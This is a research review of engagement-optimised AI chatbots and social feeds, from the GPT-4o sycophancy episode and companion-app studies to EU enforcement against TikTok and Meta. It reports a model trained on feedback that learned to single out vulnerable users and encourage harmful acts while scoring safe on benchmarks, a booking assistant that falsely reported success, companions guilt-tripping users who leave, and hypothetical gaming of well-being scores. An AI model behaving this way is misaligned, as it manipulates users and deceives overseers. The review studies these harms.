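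The live trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model to win thumbs-ups. Such a trial can confirm that the training worked, but it can't reveal a bad reward. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes a New York Times investigation, gives a less flattering account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and was overruled because users in the trial kept coming back.

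By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to include sycophancy tests in its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when live trials looked good. That last promise matters most, because in April OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to the trial results. An outsider could check whether OpenAI has kept the promise by asking which releases it has since stopped.

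The rollback may not have removed the whole problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails in March, weeks before the update, from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with the chatbot, according to The Decoder, but these cases can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

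When OpenAI announced that it would retire the agreeable GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026). Many protested, partly because they found its successor cold. These users both chose the model and said they wanted it, so neither usage logs nor satisfaction surveys would have provided evidence against it. Critics of the retirement can fairly say that OpenAI took away something these adults valued, but these users' approval doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

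### Training on simulated users

Several months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who said they were tempted.

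In the most important test, only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. This strategy earns the most reward. In a simplified version with 100 users, giving everyone sound advice pleases 98, encouraging everyone pleases two, and fitting the reply to the person pleases all 100.

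This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the model encouraged 90% of them, 1.8% of all conversations would be harmful, and an auditor who read 50 at random would have a 40% chance of finding none. The model that targeted 2% of users also scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but an assistant whose ticket-booking tool kept failing learned to talk people out of the trip instead of claiming, as it had without the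 filter, that the booking had gone through. It would mention the weather, for instance, which the filter didn't flag.

No real people took part, and the researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users rewarded. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic because its users have a good experience after doing something harmful. The study shows that ordinary training can produce a model that finds and exploits vulnerable users if their feedback rewards it, but it doesn't measure how many such users there are. The GPT-4o update is evidence that real feedback can favour flattery, though nobody has shown that the model singled out particular people.

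Later work has varied the set-up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) report that misaligned behaviour emerges when language models compete for the approval of simulated audiences. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) concerns a model that keeps learning from its own outputs, and one experiment uses simulated users who give only friendly feedback and accept refusals without complaint. If the paper's thesis is right and harmless material can gradually make a model worse, removing manipulable users from the training data would not be a complete remedy.

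Simulated users are also becoming a practical tool. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model on large engagement logs to predict how a given person will react, including the comments they would write, and uses that model to guide reinforcement learning. The model's predictions improved as the person's recorded history grew from 10 to 150 entries. A company could use such a simulator to check a chatbot for manipulation or unwelcome preference shifts before release. If it instead trained the chatbot to maximise the approval the simulator predicts, it would be running Williams and colleagues' experiment with much more realistic users.

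### Memory, goodbyes and actions

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can bring up what someone told them last week. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites evidence that this makes conversations more personal and supportive. Memory can also contain the kind of clue that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify vulnerable users.

People can grow attached to chatbots without anyone intending it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 18 Americans described using general chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with tasks such as drafting emails and gradually moved on to personal matters. Many valued the immediate, cheap and nonjudgmental help. Some worried about dependence but carried on because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden friends. Their continued use may therefore be due as much to their limited alternatives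 as to the chatbot. The study was small and included only people who already relied on chatbots, so it can't show how common this shift to personal use is.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. These messages may not have caused the difference, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may both flirt and stay longer. But a reward model that predicts whether users will continue learns from such correlations, whatever their cause.

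An agent can also take the initiative. Meta's characters can send a picture without being asked, and the version that made this a main feature, alongside other improvements, raised engagement breadth by 2.1%. A companion that messaged someone who had closed the app would go further. Every reply would count as a return visit, even if the person had been content without the app.

The best evidence on how companions keep users from leaving comes from their replies to goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by inducing guilt, hinting at something the user would miss or refusing to let the user go.

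| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Showed advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation. Across all six apps the share is 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, since Chai showed advertisements and had a lower rate than Replika, but all the apps except Flourish also sold paid extras. The audit doesn't show whether anyone designed these replies. They could also come from training on continued use, melodramatic fiction in the training data, or the people who wrote the characters.

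De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies held people for 42 to 63 seconds.

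Curiosity accounted for the extra use in the "one more thing" group, and anger helped to explain the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment did not account for the extra use. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. A company measuring engagement would count all of this as success. Participants stayed little more than a minute longer, with a companion they had only just met, so the experiment can't show what happens over months. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app, so even a company that cares only about retention has a reason to avoid them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies replies that prolong or repeat use as chatbot "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests.

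Time spent matters less when an assistant acts for someone, because the person may not be present while it works. The danger is that the person approves of the result before finding out whether it is good. The user of the booking assistant was pleased because she couldn't see that the tool had failed. A developer could avoid this by rewarding the assistant only after checking that the ticket exists, but advice about a marriage can't be checked this way.

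### Checking what companies say

Companies describe their goals differently for different products. Meta's researchers write that they optimise characters for engagement. In the 2025 statement in which it played down time spent and clicks, OpenAI also wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said that, after the GPT-4o update, it had changed how it uses feedback.

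All of this can be true of a company that still chooses between models by how many users return. To check OpenAI's statement, an overseer would need the list of reward signals and their weights, and the results the company used to decide on each release. The most convincing evidence would be a case in which OpenAI released a version because it served users better, even though it brought fewer of them back.

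Incentives have also changed since the statement. ChatGPT now carries advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). With a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power without directly earning the company anything, but advertisements can earn revenue from that hour. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often as time goes on, which could reflect either usefulness or habit.

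The company's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, is more informative. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours at a stretch, and in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the user paused or left within five minutes. The average of under 15 minutes a day suggests that ChatGPT doesn't take up most teenagers' evenings. The reminder figure means little without a comparison, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group.

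Outsiders can run some tests without a company's help, such as repeating the goodbye audit on any assistant. *CoMPASS*, a benchmark from November 2026 that is unrelated to the feed tool of the same name, tests for dependence over a whole conversation. A simulated user first defers to the chatbot on small matters, then asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally has trouble deciding anything without it. In a control version, the user avoids becoming more dependent. The test could reveal a chatbot that gives a sensible answer at each turn but encourages dependence over many turns.

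Developers report their own tests in model cards or system cards, which they publish with new models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends the tests reported in the card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants in the United States, Britain and India discuss public policy, money or health with a model. The researchers measure how often the model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. The separate measures are useful because a model may try to manipulate people and fail. But sycophancy is a different fault, since a model can flatter someone without steering them towards any particular belief or decision.

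Williams and colleagues suggest a more direct check: judging the model's replies in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which contain the clues it has learned to exploit. Only the company has those conversations.

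## Trials of chatbots' effects on well-being, and a proposed well-being mode

A chatbot's replies can reveal flattery or attempts to stop people leaving, but not whether users were better off a month later. To find that out, researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots or paid them not to use one. Most of these trials compare one chatbot with another, so they are better evidence about how to design a chatbot than about whether to use one.

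### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an early large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

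The groups differed very little. Loneliness was 0.03–0.04 points lower with the voices than with text, on a scale from 1 to 4, and dependence was 0.07–0.11 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent. These figures aren't purely randomised effects, because the analysis adjusts for how long people used the chatbot each day. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can create or hide a difference, and the version people were given did affect their daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes for text and 6.16 for the expressive voice.

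More alarmingly, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for how they had started. But this is a correlation, because the trial didn't assign anyone to spend longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, lists the team's preregistered questions, which concern voice and topic, not the amount of use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness in the first week wouldn't remove that effect. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier overall.

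Surveys over longer periods have the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being, but only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of use, with the method economists had applied to Facebook. The researchers recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. A random half gave them up for two weeks and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 SD more. Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not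 change detectably.

This is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical work. Some said that, without it, they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users did, which is evidence against explaining the correlation in the OpenAI and MIT trial simply by minutes of use. People who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years did gain more.

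I would not rely heavily on the 0.10 figure, partly because 86% of the two-week group finished the study but only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting may not remove all the bias. Participants also knew which group they were in.

### Advice that people follow

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 British adults each hold a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The share was above 60% even for high-stakes advice.

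People who discussed a problem with the chatbot ended up no happier than the control group, who discussed hobbies. Straight after the conversation, they scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a combined measure from ten questionnaires. At follow-up they were 0.02 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 below to 0.04 above, so any lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny on average. The trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

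People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. Those who act on advice may simply be readier to change something in their lives, so the first comparison doesn't prove that the advice works, though a company might present it that way.

Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved well-being slightly compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with the hobby chats. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how close they felt to the chatbot more than personalisation did, although personalisation affected what they disclosed and how they received advice. Neither trial suggests that personal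 details alone do much harm within days or weeks.

### Preferring the chatbot that serves one worse

Training chatbots on users' approval would be fairly safe if people reliably preferred the chatbot that was better for them. Several experiments have tested whether they do by recording both what people liked and how they fared.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct about as often as commercial models do or disapproved of it.

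Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They gave 1,364 Americans an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, unlabelled, and chose one to continue with.

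The largest of the month-long trials is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,028 British participants talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern in the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one.

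| Preferred chatbot | Compared with | Sign of preference | How people fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the user's side in a quarrel | Disapproving | Stated likelihood of returning 13% higher | Willingness to make amends 10% lower |
| Affirmed the user's views for three weeks | Neutral | 54.6% of a separate group chose it from three | Satisfaction with social interactions 0.20 SD lower |
| Sought a relationship for four weeks | Relationship-avoiding | 11 points more engaging in the first session, out of 100 | Emotional and social health no different, sadness at parting 6 points higher |

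The quarrel experiment links preference and outcome most directly, because the same people supplied both. But it measured intentions to apologise rather than actual apologies, and it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Some participants may also have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologise did them no harm. The team's other two experiments avoid that problem by having people imagine themselves in quarrels as the person Reddit readers had judged to be at fault. Willingness to make amends fell by 21–28% in those experiments. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust in the chatbot and a stated wish to use it again, which is weaker than being unable to do without it.

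In the three-week trial, people with the affirming chatbot spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it less, apparently because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. In the separate experiment, people who picked the affirming chatbot said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

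The four-week trial estimated the effect on emotional health at zero, with a margin of only 0.05 SD either way, so any benefit was probably small. The early ratings also overstated how much people would keep liking the chatbot. By the twentieth session, its lead in engagingness had shrunk from 11 points to 4, while sadness at parting had grown. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

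Feeling understood is arguably a benefit in itself, especially on a hedonist view of well-being. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than the others, but this effect also faded. A developer who collected ratings only after the first session would have chosen these versions without learning that their effects faded.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *When AI Gives Advice* reports that experts ranked chatbots' advice above the most popular advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness, though a high rating doesn't show that the advice improved anyone's life. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion did better than those without it. It also cites a study in which texting a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more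 than texting a chatbot. A chatbot built for well-being may therefore help some people, even if it is a poor substitute for human company.

### The proposed well-being mode

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that every provider should offer an optional chatbot mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users could switch to it for help with relationships, habits and hard decisions. Providers would keep training on user approval for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result at once. The paper does not report a trial of the mode.

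The proposal would change three defaults of training on approval. The first is when success is measured. Training on approval measures it at the end of each reply, whereas the new mode would measure it over days or weeks, by asking people about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Researchers could add established questionnaires, such as the PERMA-Profiler, which covers Seligman's five parts of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

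Some specialised chatbots already come with measures like these. *GROW* (2026) describes a one-week pilot of a coaching chatbot that used the PERMA-Profiler. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) tracks life satisfaction, relationships and sleep over four weeks. Its sample includes only the 1,284 people who completed both surveys, so it leaves out anyone who stopped using the app and didn't return for the second survey.

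Another choice is whose interests count. When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the user rates the reply and the other party never sees it. Anderson and colleagues would limit harm to other people and to a society's shared facts, and check whether the chatbot affirms some groups of users and challenges others.

Finally, users would choose how the assistant should behave by picking one of three roles. An invented example, in which a man wants to resign by email tonight, illustrates them here.

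| Role | What it does | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Carries out the request | Drafts the email |
| Collaborator | Thinks the matter through with the user | Compares resigning now with finding another job first |
| Coach | Challenges the user when it matters | Points out that he wanted to save three months' rent before leaving, and asks what has changed |

The coach would have to give a brief reason for disagreeing, based on the evidence or the user's stated goals. The user could still overrule the coach and get the email he asked for. The mode would also look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or reliance on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. It might then slow the conversation down, mention the pattern or suggest another role.

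It is still unclear whether being challenged makes people better off. In the three-week trial, the challenging chatbot did not improve people's mood any more than the affirming one did. The trials give developers good reason to reduce flattery, but they are not yet evidence that a chatbot coach would help people.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot twice a week whether a man who rarely answers her messages is interested in her. Each time it tells her that he is probably busy, and she likes the reply. Two months later she wishes she had accepted sooner that he wasn't interested. By then she has had 16 conversations and received perhaps 160 replies, and her one expression of regret doesn't identify which replies were at fault. A friend who told her the same thing may even be to blame instead.

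Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem: working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result. Approval can be measured after every reply, while signs of regret are rare, late and noisy, so training tends to optimise for approval. Anderson and colleagues describe several ways round this, which vary widely in the resources they require.

The method that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The method that needs the most is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes and train the model towards those that ended in less regret.

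A method of intermediate cost uses a second model to predict the eventual outcome while the conversation is still going on. Each reply then earns the change in that prediction. Say the woman starts with a predicted chance of 0.50 of being glad of the conversation later. A comforting reply lowers this to 0.45, and a question about how the man has behaved raises it to 0.60, so the replies earn −0.05 and +0.15. If she reports a month later that she is glad, which counts as 1, the final step earns 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The total is

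−0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.50 = 1 − 0.50,

or the real outcome minus the first prediction. The predictions in between cancel out, so errors in them don't change which behaviour earns the most overall. This technique is called potential-based shaping.

The guarantee fails if she never answers the follow-up. The total is then 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which depends entirely on the second model's prediction, so training will reinforce whatever that model overrates. Most users ignore surveys, so the guarantee would usually fail.

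Comparing two finished versions of a chatbot is more manageable. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD takes 6,300 answers per version. If 5% of users respond, the company must invite 126,000 people per version, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with such evaluations and training on the answers only after validating them. They accept that follow-ups about people's private lives could become a form of surveillance, and would keep them voluntary and minimal. This protects privacy but makes the answers less representative.

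### Who decides what is good for the user

Many people will object that a company should not decide what is good for them. Any well-being target involves contested values, and a coach's persistence could turn into pressure. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, know its aims, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to overrule it or leave. They concede that defaults, labels and menu design could still steer people.

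This answers the charge of coercion well. A company that trains on users' approval has also chosen what counts, although the verdicts at least come from users. Under the new mode, someone has to decide between measures that can conflict. For example, a man training for a marathon on an injured knee may be making excellent progress towards his goal while harming his health.

The reply gives less reason to think that the mode would reach the people who need it. In the experiment with unlabelled chatbots, most people chose the affirming one. A clear label might lead more people to choose a challenging one, particularly if they choose before they are upset. But few people change settings, as Meta found when it let users hide like counts.

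People may also not realise that the choice concerns them. One of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees noticed the drift from practical to personal matters only when they wondered why a conversation with a chatbot was so upsetting. Someone who relies on a chatbot because they lack other help might gladly choose a coach, or might avoid it as one more source of judgement.

The right to overrule the coach has a similar weakness, since people will most want to use it when they are angry or desperate for reassurance. A provider could let users set a delay in advance, so that switching the coach off takes a day, much like the time limits that people in *Digital Addiction* set on their own phones. It could also ask everyone to pick a mode when their questions first become personal, with none preselected. Making the well-being mode the default would reach more people, but it would greatly weaken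 the reply to the charge of paternalism.

Stating the mode's aims helps users choose, but it may not protect them from bad advice. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

### Gaming a well-being score

A well-being score is still a proxy, and training could raise it without helping anyone. For example, a score might measure users' progress towards their goals. If 100 users set ambitious goals and 30 succeed, the success rate is 30%. A coach that talked them all into easy goals might raise it to 90%, even if they achieved less. Fixing the goals at the start would prevent this, but it would also penalise a coach for helping someone abandon a bad goal.

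An assistant could also game a measure of regret by discouraging people from taking risks they might later regret, such as moving abroad, or by persuading them afterwards that things had turned out well. The second method raises the same problem as Alice and her junk food, because the assistant would be shaping the judgement the company uses to assess it.

Asking people whether the advice helped is no safer. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. A chatbot could therefore score well by persuading people to follow its advice.

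Several measures are harder to game than one, particularly if they include sleep or contact with friends. Keeping some measures out of training also helps, because developers can then detect gaming when the training score rises and the held-out measures do not.

A company could test the mode by giving it to a random half of the users who ask for it and making the others wait three months. It would then survey both halves, including people who had stopped using the chatbot, with questions it had never used in training. The result would apply only to people who ask for such a mode. To learn how the mode affects other users, the company could offer it to a random group of them and compare the whole group, including those who declined, with users who received no offer.

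## The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for ways they may be harming their users, though no law requires a company to offer a well-being mode. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the DSA against these platforms. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over designs that promote engagement. In the latest of these findings, it said TikTok should stop using viewing time to choose videos.

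### How the law reaches engagement

The Commission's cases rest mainly on the DSA's duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA does not use the term "addictive design", as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) points out.

| Article of the DSA | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 25 | No online platform may deceive or manipulate users through its interface |
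| 27 | Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems |
| 28 | Platforms must protect minors |
| 34 | Very large platforms must assess risks, including to physical and mental well-being |
| 35 | Very large platforms must reduce those risks, for instance by testing and adapting their recommenders |
| 38 | Very large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users |
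| 40 | Very large platforms must give regulators and researchers access to data |

A company can break Articles 34 and 35 by assessing a risk badly or doing too little about it, even if nobody has proved that its feed made anyone ill. When the Commission opened the TikTok case, it referred to "actual or foreseeable negative effects" (quoted in BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors*, 2024). The small average effects in the deactivation and ranking trials are therefore not a complete defence, since they could hide a foreseeable risk to people with eating disorders.

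TikTok's feed without profiling has made little difference so far. Only 0.2% of users choose it, according to an official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report based on one by Politico. Few people change any default, so the figure is weak evidence that users prefer personalised videos, though they may. It is better evidence that a remedy will reach few people if they have to look for it in the settings.

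A preliminary finding is similar to a formal charge. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) describes the procedure after one is issued. The company may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. A company can also offer binding commitments. TikTok closed the advertising part of its case this way in December 2025.

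*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine, 6% of that, would be about $11 billion. The Commission fined X only €120 million in December 2025, according to Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában*. That fine concerned misleading verification badges, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it isn't much of a guide to how large a fine for breaching the well-being duties would be.

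### Night use and frequent opening

In February 2026, two years after opening the case, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could do. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). This mode resembles the impulsive side of the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

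The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Platforms usually treat frequent opening as a success because they use it to measure retention. But a teenager who opens TikTok 20 times a day may be answering friends' messages or using the app compulsively. Night use is easier to interpret because it often replaces sleep.

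Neither indicator is accurate enough to diagnose individuals. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 teenagers use the app compulsively, and that 80% of them are often on it after midnight, compared with 20% of the others. An alarm for frequent night use would flag 40 compulsive users and 190 others, so about 17% of the teenagers flagged would be compulsive users. That may be accurate enough for suggesting a break, but not for locking an account.

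The indicators are more useful for comparing designs. TikTok could switch off autoplay after 10 p.m. for a random half of its teenage users and see whether they used the app less at night. It would need to track both indicators, because a change that reduced the number of visits could also make each visit longer.

The figures the Commission has given publicly are less convincing than its choice of indicators. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that 13- to 18-year-olds use it after midnight far more than any other platform (Associated Press, *EU accuses TikTok of ‘addictive design’ that harms children*, WTOP News, 2026). He gave no source for these figures. He also said that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users are children, which can't be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18.

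TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and pointed to its screen-time limits, sleep reminders and parental time limits for teenagers' accounts. The Commission had already examined such tools and considered them ineffective, because users can easily dismiss the reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. The objection to reminders needs more evidence. Someone who still wants to watch will dismiss any reminder, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that reminders fail. TikTok, like OpenAI, would have to withhold reminders from a random group of users to find out whether they work.

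The Commission said TikTok should change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", adapting its recommender, and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

### The finding against Meta

On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, in a case it had opened in May 2024. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, the Commission found that Meta had not considered available information about minors' use at night, or how optimising formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use. Meta turns on its time-management tools by default for teenagers, but the Commission judged them inadequate because teenagers can easily dismiss them.

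Meta disagreed and said the Commission had overlooked "significant steps" it had taken since the investigation began. Engadget's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* reports that the company cited its Teen Accounts, which let parents block access at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. These controls are stronger than a reminder, but only for teenagers whose parents use them.

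The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommenders "less engagement-driven", as quoted in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026). An inspector can see at once whether autoplay is off, but would find it much harder to judge whether a recommender has become less engagement-driven, since Meta could lower one weight in the value model and claim to have complied. In July, the Commission was still investigating two other parts of the case, Meta's age checks for under-13s and the effect of its recommenders on minors.

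### Rabbit holes and the "not interested" button

On 6 November 2026, the Commission made a more specific preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of "rabbit holes". It describes these in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* as endless, repeated exposure to similar videos, for example about sadness, isolation or body image. An official told Politico that this was the first time the Commission had directly addressed engagement-based recommendation.

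The videos concerned are legal, and a single one may do no harm. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that TikTok's system treats watching or liking a weight-loss video as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same. The Commission found that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed did not sufficiently reduce this repetition. It also found that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. UNN's *The EU has brought serious accusations against TikTok*, which draws on the Guardian, reports an example from officials in which videos about diets and body image kept coming after a user tapped the button on a video about eating habits. Refreshing the feed interrupted them only briefly.

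This can happen if, for example, a feed scores each topic by the number of seconds a user has watched, minus 60 for every tap on "not interested" (all numbers here are invented). A girl has watched 40 diet videos for 20 seconds each and 25 cooking videos for 16 seconds each, and has tapped the button on three diet videos. Diets score 800 − 180 = 620 and cooking scores 400. Her taps have lowered the score for diets, but diets still rank first, and would with any penalty below about 133 per tap.

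TikTok could instead remove a topic for a month whenever someone taps the button, no matter how long they have spent watching it. It would then have to decide how broad a topic is. If the button removes only near-copies of one video, the girl will keep seeing diet videos, but if it removes everything about food and bodies, she may lose recipes and videos of people recovering from anorexia. TikTok could ask her which she meant, though she would have to tap once more.

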